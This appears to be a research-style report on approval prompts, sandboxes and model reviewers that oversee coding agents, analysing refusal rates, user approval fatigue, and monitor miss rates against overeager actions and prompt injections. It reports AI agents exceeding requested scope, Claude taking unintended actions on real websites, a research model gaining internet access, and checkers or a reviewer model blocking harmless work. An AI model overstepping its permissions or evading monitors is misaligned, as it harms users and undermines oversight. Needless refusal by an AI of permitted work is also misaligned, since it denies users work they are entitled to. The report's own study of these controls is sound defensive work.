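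None of these experiments involved refusing commands simply because a checker couldn't read them. Whether an agent can recover from such a refusal probably depends on which feature of the command caused it. If a checker rejects `wc -l *.py`, the agent can list the folder and name the files, which takes one more call. It can replace a short loop with several separate commands. But a Python program that reconciles two spreadsheets has no readable equivalent in shell, so the agent will have to stop unless it has a typed tool for spreadsheets. Clear reasons for a refusal would help the agent replace wildcards and loops, but it would still need the spreadsheet tool.

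### The chance of finishing a session

A simple model combines the unreadable rate with the recovery rate. Let *u* be the chance that a call is unreadable, *r* the chance that the agent finds another way after a refusal, and *n* the number of calls in the session. A call stops the agent only if it is unreadable and the agent fails to recover, which has probability *u*(1 − *r*). If every call is independent of the others, the chance of getting through the session without stopping is

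(1 − *u*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

A median session in everyday use has 25 tool calls, of which at least 10.6% would be unreadable to a simple checker at Opus-4.8's floor for work across web services. With a recovery rate of 4/7, each call has a 4.5% chance of stopping the agent, and 31% of sessions finish. With a recovery rate of 95%, 88% do. The table adds two other cases, one with GPT-5.5's floor for document work and one with the average length of an unattended run on GitHub:

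| Session | Unreadable share of calls | Finish with no recovery | Finish with 4/7 recovery | Finish with 95% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median session, 25 calls | 10.6% | 6% | 31% | 88% |
| The same, document work | 37% | Under 1% | 1% | 63% |
| Unattended run, 46 calls | 8.8% | 1% | 17% | 82% |

"More than half" therefore sounds better than it is. For sessions like the median one, the agent would have to recover from 74% of refusals to finish half of them, and from 96% to finish nine in ten. The formula also leaves out refusals of readable commands that are missing from the allowlist, so the agent would finish fewer sessions than it predicts.

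Even a checker that rarely makes mistakes can keep an agent from finishing a long session. The checker in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refuses a command it can't parse only if the text also contains signs of danger, and it wrongly refuses 0.91% of harmless commands on the paper's main test. At that rate, an agent that never recovered from a wrongful refusal would get through 100 harmless shell commands 40% of the time. An agent that recovered from four in seven wrongful refusals would get through them 68% of the time.

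### What happens when refusals cluster

The independence assumption is certainly wrong, and it usually makes the formula underestimate how many sessions finish. Suppose half of all sessions contain no unreadable commands and the other half contain twice the average share. The overall rate is still 10.6%, but with 4/7 recovery, 55% of sessions finish instead of 31%. Recovery may also cluster by session. If unreadable commands were spread evenly, but an agent recovered from every refusal in 4/7 of its sessions and from none in the rest, about 60% would finish.

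Recovery probably clusters, because an agent that learns from one refusal not to use wildcards can avoid them for the rest of the session, while an agent with no substitute for Python will fail each time it needs Python.

The experiment with operating-system restrictions shows how strongly blocked actions can cluster. Davidovich and colleagues counted 5,800 blocked actions in 2,051 runs under the strictest policy, or 2.8 per run. If these had been spread at random, about 94% of runs would have contained at least one, but only 33% did. Repeated attempts explain part of the difference, since 62% of the blocked network requests went to a destination the agent had already been blocked from reaching in the same run. Even without those repeats, a random spread would put a blocked action in about 71% of runs. Five tasks accounted for more than half of the blocked actions, and 14 tasks had none.

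A company therefore can't infer much about any particular team from the average loss, because a strict checker may hardly affect most sessions but make one kind of work nearly impossible.

The formula is also too optimistic because it treats a session that doesn't stop as a success. In the same experiment, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs on the 82 solvable tasks when restrictions were added, while runs that used up their time rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Successful runs with restrictions needed 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same tasks without them. Runs with at least one blocked action succeeded about 20 percentage points less often than runs with none, both on tasks where the usual solution still worked (59.1% against 80.5%) and on tasks where it didn't (46.7% against 66.2%). The researchers point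 out that these gaps don't show that the blocks caused the failures, since harder tasks lead to more blocks and more failures.

### What waiting costs

Under ask-by-default, the main loss is time. Agents in everyday use make about 155 tool calls per hour of work, so prompting on 10.6% of them would mean about 16 prompts an hour. Answering each within 30 seconds would add 8 minutes to every hour of the agent's work. Taking five minutes, as a user in a meeting easily might, would add 82 minutes and more than double the length of the job.

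Unattended runs lose the most work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. At 155 calls an hour, a seven-hour run has about 1,085 calls, and about 115 of them would be unreadable at the rate above. An ask-by-default checker would probably have stopped the agent within minutes and left it idle until morning. A deny-by-default checker would hardly have done better, because under the formula the agent would have to recover from 99.4% of refusals to have an even chance of working through the night.

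People also spend time maintaining the rules. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck it was tedious to maintain lists of approved commands by hand and then watch the checker reject commands joined by pipes.

When a model reviewer replaces most prompts, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic (Vorwerck). Anthropic also reports that, at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted the reviewer, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests.

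The first figure is plausible, but it measures how long the agent runs without interruption, not how much work it completes. Removing most prompts lengthens the time between them almost by definition. People may also have started giving the agent longer tasks once they could leave it alone.

The second figure is a closer measure of useful work, but the developers in the comparison chose whether to turn on the mode for long autonomous runs. Those who did probably relied on agents more already, and they may have been producing more pull requests before they turned it on. Anthropic doesn't report assigning the mode at random or comparing the same developers before and after the switch. Pull requests also vary in how much work they contain, from fixing a spelling mistake to replacing a whole component, and reviewers reject some of them.

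Anthropic could probably get a better estimate from its own records. In August 2026 it made the reviewer the default on some plans and left it optional on others. It could compare how output changed in each group, including people who never changed the setting.

Until then, 25% is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the work these customers lose to prompts. That is small compared with a ninefold change in uninterrupted running time, presumably because many developers do something else while the agent waits, or had already allowed the commands they use most. The average also combines people who sit beside their agent with people who leave it running overnight, who can lose the whole job to a single unanswered prompt.

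## How does the friction affect which oversight people adopt?

A developer who tires of approval prompts can get rid of most of them in seconds. The main coding agents let users turn approvals off or write rules that allow whole classes of commands, and users can also approve prompts without reading them. The drawbacks of a strict checker therefore include whatever protection people give up to avoid it.

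### Turning approvals off

Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of the Kiro command-line sessions they sampled started with `trust-all-tools` on, a setting that turns approvals off. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, the equivalent setting. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI users who switch Codex to Full Access, which removes the sandbox along with the prompts, but don't say how many do this.

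Some of these sessions were probably quite safe. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can do little damage. Neither vendor says how many of its unprompted sessions ran in such an environment. The figures count sessions rather than users, so a small group of heavy users could account for many of them.

### Rules that allow almost everything

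Other users leave approvals on but write rules so broad that few prompts remain. A sizable minority of OpenAI users allow every command beginning with `python`. Trębacz and colleagues found a configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second Codex with no approvals or sandbox.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which is nearly equivalent. These last two figures could be percentages of all active users, in which case almost half had a rule that allows practically anything, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about a quarter did (48% of 49.5%).

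Interpreter rules turn off the checker for the commands it has the most trouble reading, so the commands left for review are mostly ones it could read anyway. The user still sees an occasional prompt and may well believe the session is supervised.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This is its largest figure but the least informative, because clicking "don't ask again" may save a rule that covers only a command like `npm test`.

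### Approving without close review

Some people keep the approval prompts but barely look at them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. They recruited the developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a paid study site.

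Of the 203 developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

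Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' actions more carefully either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People asked to approve a command they can't read have nothing similar to check.

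The survey has several weaknesses:

- The respondents described their own behaviour, and they weren't a representative sample of developers.
- Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and excluded 251 of them for being completed too quickly. This probably removed many fraudulent answers, but perhaps some honest ones too.
- They didn't ask about allowlists. Someone who has allowed every routine command sees a very different set of prompts from someone who has allowed none.
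- Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible, so the 64% isn't a rate of mistakes.

Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many prompts each person received. They hypothesize that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leave testing this to future work.

### Does friction cause these choices?

The usage figures show only that frequent prompts and weak oversight occur together. Kiro and Claude Code both prompted often, and neither vendor reports a comparison group that saw fewer prompts. A person who starts a session in bypass mode may be avoiding the prompts they saw in earlier sessions, but they may also be working in a container or have copied a colleague's settings.

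All three vendors blame friction. Trębacz and colleagues use the heading "Approval friction harms security". Giri and Raina write that many users turned on `trust-all-tools` after enough prompts, and Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, towards bypassing the checks. These accounts are plausible, but each vendor was promoting a model reviewer that removes the prompts.

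Users' explanations are better evidence of how friction affects their choices. One Kiro user complained in a public issue report that constantly approving actions "kills momentum". *Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews with a survey. In it, a practitioner who sometimes bypasses permissions from the start said that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

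Friction almost certainly leads some people to switch approvals off. The users who gave this explanation had no product to sell, and it fits their behaviour, though people can misjudge their own motives. It is not known how many people switch approvals off for this reason, or how many prompts it takes before they do.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the refusal rate was much lower after 50 or more prompts than early in a session, which is some evidence that the number of prompts matters. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The experiment also measured attention to prompts, not the decision to turn them off.

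An experiment with people who don't write software suggests that if too many prompts make people careless, showing fewer won't necessarily make them careful again. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

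One group approved or refused every action. A second group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts. The second group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (95% interval 8 to 32). Most of the overreach that got through did so because somebody approved it at a prompt. Fewer prompts didn't guarantee better decisions, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts because the two designs also differed in other ways.

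### How the defaults changed

During 2026, vendors began to pass routine approvals to a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the company's model reviewer in March as a safer alternative to bypass mode for long jobs. It then became the default in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Preview of the model reviewer on the Team plan |
| July 10 | Available to all users |
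| August 14 | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 25 | Default for interactive sessions through other companies' cloud platforms |
| September 28 | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and platform |

Enterprise customers got the model reviewer as their starting mode about six weeks later than individuals and small teams. In August, Anthropic said it was giving Enterprise administrators time to review the change. An earlier version of the documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and cloud platforms. The current version says that interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start with the model reviewer. Anthropic is changing its other Claude apps separately, and said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations.

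Kiro added a model reviewer on November 10 but did not change its default. Giri and Raina describe the reviewer as off until a user turns it on. Only paying customers can use it, and they are charged for the actions it reviews. The `trust-all-tools` option remains available.

OpenAI released its reviewer in April, and by the end of the month it accounted for most of the tokens OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. That shows considerable internal adoption, but the share of tokens probably overstates the share of staff who use it, because the mode suits long jobs that use many tokens.

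A new default mainly affects people who have never chosen a setting. In Claude Code, people who have saved a different starting mode keep it, although they may see a one-time prompt offering to switch. The new default is therefore least likely to affect people who have made bypass mode their default.

The new default can be stricter than manual approval for users with broad allow rules, because the harness suspends those rules while the model reviewer is on.

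According to its changelog, Anthropic also withdrew a change in September that had made Claude Code deny some commands its checker couldn't analyse, such as `time -p make build`, which runs a build and reports how long it took. Claude Code went back to asking the user about these commands. The changelog gives no reason, but developers would probably dislike a checker that stopped them from timing a build. In November, Anthropic added an optional setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person, so users can still choose the strict policy.

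The staggered rollout could help settle whether friction causes people to turn approvals off. From mid-August to late September, individuals and small teams had the new default while Enterprise customers did not. If prompts were making people use bypass mode, its use should have fallen in the first group before the second. Anthropic has the records to check this, and the result would be stronger evidence than any of the survey answers.

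### People and the model reviewer on the same commands

Anthropic justified the new default partly by comparing people with its model reviewer. In the experiment described above, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the model reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The remaining numbers follow from the totals:

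| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the reviewer would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed.

The gap is much too large to be chance, but it may be smaller in ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to protect, and Anthropic inserted clearly dangerous commands into unrelated coding work. A reviewer that compares each action with the user's request should catch such commands easily, but many real mistakes are closer to what the user wanted. The reported comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much harmless work the reviewer would have blocked.

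People did far better in Yan's experiment. Its figures imply that participants asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach. A third group relied on a model reviewer, which blocked about 6 points less, a difference that could be chance. The participants' only task was to supervise the agent, the session had only 18 actions, and each prompt described its action in plain language. Anthropic's testers were busy coding, and they caught only 17% even early in a session.

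So the number of prompts can't be the whole explanation. People seem able to judge an agent's actions reasonably well when they understand the request and have time to think about it, but they have neither the understanding nor the time when an unreadable shell command appears in the middle of other work.

Anthropic also graded flagged sessions from real use. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those with the model reviewer and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own modes, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

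### When a looser rule protects more

A strict rule protects nobody while it is switched off. If harmful commands are spread evenly across sessions, the share a rule stops is

share stopped = share of sessions that keep the rule × share of harmful commands it stops while on

Suppose a strict rule stops 95% of harmful commands while it is on, and a looser one stops 80%. Suppose also that people keep the looser rule on in 95% of sessions. The looser rule then stops 76% of all harmful commands. These inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument, not measurements. The strict rule's result depends on how many sessions keep it:

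| Sessions that keep the strict rule (assumed) | Harmful commands it stops | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 76% |
| 87% | 82% | 76% |
| 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 75% | 71% | 76% |
| 50% | 48% | 76% |

The 87% row uses Kiro's share of sessions that began with approvals on, and the 75% row uses Claude Code's. The strict rule comes out ahead at 87% and behind at 75%. But both products asked the user about doubtful commands. A rule that refused every unreadable command would stop far more work, so people would probably turn it off more often.

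Broad allow rules weaken the strict rule further. Take the 87% case and assume that half of harmful commands run through Python. If a quarter of the sessions that keep the strict rule also allow all Python commands, the strict rule stops only 47.5% of harmful commands in those sessions. Its overall share falls from 82% to 72%, below that of the looser rule. (This assumes that the looser rule comes with a reviewer that ignores such allowances, as Claude Code's does.)

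The calculation also depends heavily on which sessions lose their protection. If people turn the strict rule off in 25% of sessions, mostly for long unattended jobs, and those sessions contain half of all harmful commands, the rule stops 48% of harmful commands overall. If people turn it off only inside disposable containers, which hold nothing of value, it still stops 95% of the commands that could do damage. The looser rule can't stop more than 80% in either case. Vendors' figures for bypass mode would be much more useful if they separated sessions in containers from sessions on a developer's own machine.

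The arithmetic behind the argument for looser rules is therefore correct, but we can't tell whether a particular rule is too strict without knowing how often people abandon it and what they are doing when they do. No vendor has published both.

### Where strict limits last

The trade-off changes when the person who sees the prompts can't turn them off. In Claude Code, an administrator can remove the model reviewer for a whole organisation or write deny rules, which apply even in bypass mode.

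Claude Code has an optional setting that makes it ask before reading files outside the project's working folders. With the setting on, it also asks about any command its parser can't trace, such as one that changes folders more than once, even if the command names no outside file. These prompts appear even in bypass mode, unless a sandbox already enforces the folder limit.

Administrators sometimes choose a less strict option. Garner Health, for example, used the same kind of central control to make the model reviewer the default for all 550 of its employees.

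Many people also say they keep firm limits when a mistake would be serious. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 56.1% of respondents would never give an agent administrator rights, and 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 63% require approval or a warning before risky actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

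People under pressure may not keep to these stated limits. Yan's participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 standing rules they wrote, but they did so before seeing any of the day's prompts, and then approved much of the overreach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or cause other serious harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The survey doesn't show why, but it suggests that high stakes alone don't keep people attentive, so someone other than the user may need to enforce a limit that has to hold.

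Leading AI companies imposed such limits on their own work after several incidents in 2026. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

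These limits block harmless downloads as well as attacks, and both companies accepted this drawback after seeing what could go wrong. The companies also made this decision themselves, rather than leaving it to engineers waiting for jobs to finish. But cutting off internet access doesn't require anyone to read the agent's commands, so it may be easier to tolerate than a rule that blocks every command the monitor can't read.

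## Which designs refuse fewer harmless actions, and what do they miss?

A deny-by-default checker refuses `python3 fix.py` because the text doesn't show what the script will do. Developers have other ways to handle such a command, and each relies on different information:

| Response | Information it needs | Harmless work it still stops | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the command in a sandbox | Which files and network addresses the job needs | Work that needs anything else | Damage inside the permitted area |
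| Ask a model reviewer | What the command probably does and what the user wanted | Actions the user wanted but never clearly requested | Actions that resemble the request but exceed it |
| Offer typed tools that programs can loop over | What each tool does | Work that no tool covers | The right tool used on the wrong target |
| Ask the agent for plainer commands | What the named programs do | Work that has no plain form | Anything the checker wrongly allows |

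### Limiting effects instead of reading text

A sandbox acts only when the running program tries to open a file or contact another machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex runs commands on macOS through `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that limits them. On Linux it uses `bwrap`, which controls the folders a command can reach, and `seccomp`, which blocks selected requests to the operating system. The same limits apply whether the command is a loop, a heredoc or a plain `rm`.

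By default, Codex commands can write to the project folder and temporary folders but can't use the network. This blocks some ordinary work, so the agent has to ask for permission to go beyond the sandbox. Installing a package usually requires a download, and `git commit` writes to the project's `.git` folder, which Codex keeps read-only. Even after a user has permitted certain websites, a test that connects to a database on the same machine needs its own exception.

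*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. That figure counts only prompts, so it doesn't show how many unreadable commands the sandbox handled.

Setting up these sandboxes takes some work. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages, `bubblewrap` and `socat`. Anthropic says that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless someone has changed a setting to make this an error. Codex's Linux sandbox may fail inside a Docker container. OpenAI suggests turning the sandbox off in that case and relying on the container. Codex's cloud version avoids many download requests by installing packages in a setup phase with network access, before the agent starts working offline.

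The rules also need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

A sandbox doesn't prevent harm done within its limits. An agent that may write to the project folder can delete uncommitted work there, though Codex protects committed work by making the `.git` folder read-only. Anthropic warns that data the agent can read can still leak from any sandbox with network access. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's file tools run outside it.

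Even so, Anthropic bases its designs on fixed limits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes the company's case for limiting file access, network access and execution directly rather than relying only on prompts or a model's judgement. Anthropic revised its designs after failures, some of which occurred through network routes it had permitted.

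### Claude Code's two-stage reviewer

Claude Code's model reviewer works in what Anthropic calls auto mode. Anthropic describes the process, and its current documentation adds some details:

1. The harness applies the user's deny rules and any rules that explicitly require a prompt.
2. It approves actions that match the user's allow rules. In auto mode it sets aside rules that permit arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access, any `python` or `node` command, or any script run through a package manager. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply.
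3. It approves tools that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control.
4. It sends everything else to the reviewer's first stage, where a model answers yes or no in a single token. The instructions tell the model to lean towards blocking.
5. If the first stage flags the action, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. This second answer is final.
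6. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands over to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Anthropic says its list of the rules to set aside in step 2 is a best effort and will inevitably be incomplete. It says users can also choose to send nearly every shell command to the reviewer, which adds a short wait each time.

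The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. If the agent writes `fix.py` and later runs it, the reviewer has the program's text, whereas a static checker has only the command. A script that was already in the project is harder to review because, even if the agent opens it, its contents arrive as tool output, which the harness removes.

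Anthropic chose this input partly to stop the agent from arguing its case to the reviewer, and partly to keep out hostile text from files and web pages. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tools' output made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The two stages make different kinds of error:

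| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 calls, and the second stage released all but about 40 of them. Because the second stage can only release actions, it can't lower the miss rate. On the 52 overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second stage raised the number of misses from about three to nine. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%.

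Anthropic doesn't report a separate false-alarm rate for shell commands or for the subset that a static checker can't read, which may well have a higher rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change made the reviewer worse overall.

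The reviewer seems to miss fewer attacks when it has more context, such as whether a repository is public. After the safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by adding such context, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Missing context also causes false alarms. By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the repository's remote copies, so it may block an upload to the team's shared storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. Anthropic lets users write these entries in ordinary prose, which is easier than configuring a sandbox, but they still have to keep the list up to date.

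### How a 0.4% false-alarm rate adds up

If each call independently has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is

1 − 0.996ⁿ

The next table applies this to the median and mean sessions in everyday use, and to a seven-hour overnight run at 155 calls an hour:

| Session | Expected false alarms, both stages | Chance of at least one | Expected false alarms, first stage alone |
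|---|---|---|---|
| 25 calls | 0.1 | 10% | 2 |
| 101 calls | 0.4 | 33% | 9 |
| 1,085 calls | 4.3 | 99% | 92 |

The chance reaches 50% after 173 calls, or a little over an hour of the agent's work.

The one real figure to compare with this comes from Anthropic, which says about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal. That matches the first row, but Gusto's sessions may have been longer or shorter than 25 calls, and some of the refusals were presumably justified.

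Four false alarms in a night do little damage if the agent works around each one. To have a 50% chance of finishing without getting stuck, it would need to recover from 84% of them, compared with 99.4% of a static checker's refusals.

Independent false alarms would rarely trigger the handover to a user, because three would almost never come in a row, but related false alarms easily could trigger it. If the job requires repeated uploads to a server that the reviewer doesn't treat as trusted, the agent may get three refusals within a minute, which would end an unattended run. A low average false-alarm rate therefore protects overnight work only if someone has first listed the places the job needs to reach.

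Misses add up in the same way. If all 40 or so blocks in Anthropic's 10,000 calls were justified, a catch rate of 83% would mean that about eight more overeager actions got through, or roughly one per overnight run. That is an upper estimate, and many such actions would do no lasting damage.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that commands inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent asks to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent receives the request and a shortened transcript. Unlike Claude Code's, this transcript includes tool outputs. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, but it rarely does.

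The reviewer assesses how much harm the action could do and how clearly the user authorised it. It refuses critical-risk actions and requires enough authorisation for high-risk ones. Lower-risk actions can proceed when the policy allows. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

After a refusal, the agent must find a substantially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user. The harness interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of exactly the same action, which the reviewer then checks again.

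Because most actions never left the sandbox, the reviewer refused only 0.07% of all actions in OpenAI's internal use, or fewer than one in an overnight run of 1,085 calls. Trębacz and colleagues also measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer catches:

| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections (hostile instructions planted in what the agent reads) | 99.3% | 0.7% |
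| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The prompt-injection figure covers running outside code, leaking secrets and uploading data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, although they thought most of the added misses weren't serious enough to block. In MonitoringBench, the reviewer gets credit for a run if it would refuse any action in it, which is easier than catching every bad action.

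The miss rates for overeager actions, 10% for OpenAI's reviewer and 17% for Anthropic's, aren't comparable because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Anthropic's reviewer missed only 5.7% of data leaks when the cases were synthetic. The false-alarm rates, 0.07% for OpenAI and 0.4% for Anthropic, aren't comparable either, because OpenAI's sandbox handles most actions before they reach the reviewer.

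Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so the difference is mostly due to the models. Without a sandbox or reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked.

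OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases where it approved commands it shouldn't have, and they say it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox, by adding the specific folders and commands they need, before loosening the reviewer.

### Why an independent test found far more errors

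Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer with AmPermBench, a set of 128 operations requests. The agent had to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches, and a fixed reference answer specified which targets it was allowed to touch. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026 and examined the 253 actions that would change something:

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
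| Anthropic's tests | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 22 of 111 (20%) | 115 of 142 (81%) |
| Actions that reached the reviewer | 22 of 69 (32%) | 64 of 91 (70%) |
| File edits inside the project | 0 of 42 | 51 of 51 |

Part of the gap comes from file edits, which skip the reviewer by design. The benchmark kept its stored objects and simulated jobs in files inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited those files instead. Real clusters rarely keep their job lists in a project folder, so these misses are partly an effect of the simulation. They would matter to teams that store live configuration alongside their code.

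Even without the file edits, the reviewer missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions. The requests were deliberately ambiguous and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with nearly identical names. Anthropic's sample of overeager actions came from ordinary work, where overreach is probably more obvious. Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable.

The false-alarm rates have different denominators. Anthropic divided by all the tool calls in its sample, while Ji and colleagues left out read-only actions. Their count of false alarms also includes repeated attempts at the same blocked command. Service restarts, where such retries were common, account for 13 of the 22.

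The two evaluations also define errors differently. Anthropic wants its reviewer to stop an agent that is told "cancel my job", searches the cluster and picks the closest match, because the user never named that job. AmPermBench contains similar requests, but it counts a block as a false alarm if the agent picked a job that the reference answer permits.

### Telling the reviewer what the user permits

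The benchmark's reference answers cause a deeper problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the 128 requests with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, although Ji and colleagues describe the reference answers as a mechanical application of the limits in each request.

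In one case, for example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. No reviewer could have known about that limit, although a cautious one might have asked.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again:

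| Reviewer | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

False alarms and misses both fell sharply, which is unusual because making the threshold stricter or looser reduces one but increases the other. The Claude Code figures are rough because they include only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three runs on those same actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. The drop in Codex's false alarms could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

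Stronger reviewer models didn't reliably help. Using Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions, and the harness treats a refusal to answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, it raised false alarms from 23 to 134.

The study's results also bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common review procedure. Without stated limits, adding tool outputs left the miss rate about the same (58% before, 62% after), which fits Anthropic's finding that they didn't help. With stated limits, adding tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job, so a reviewer that can't look up the owner can't apply the rule "only my jobs".

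These are best-case results, because the researchers derived the added sentences from the reference answers. Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong. But stating the limits also changed what the agents did, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 full reruns.

A clear request may therefore help more than a better reviewer. But a clear request can't show what an unreadable program will do, and most AmPermBench actions were readable.

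### Showing the reviewer what a command does

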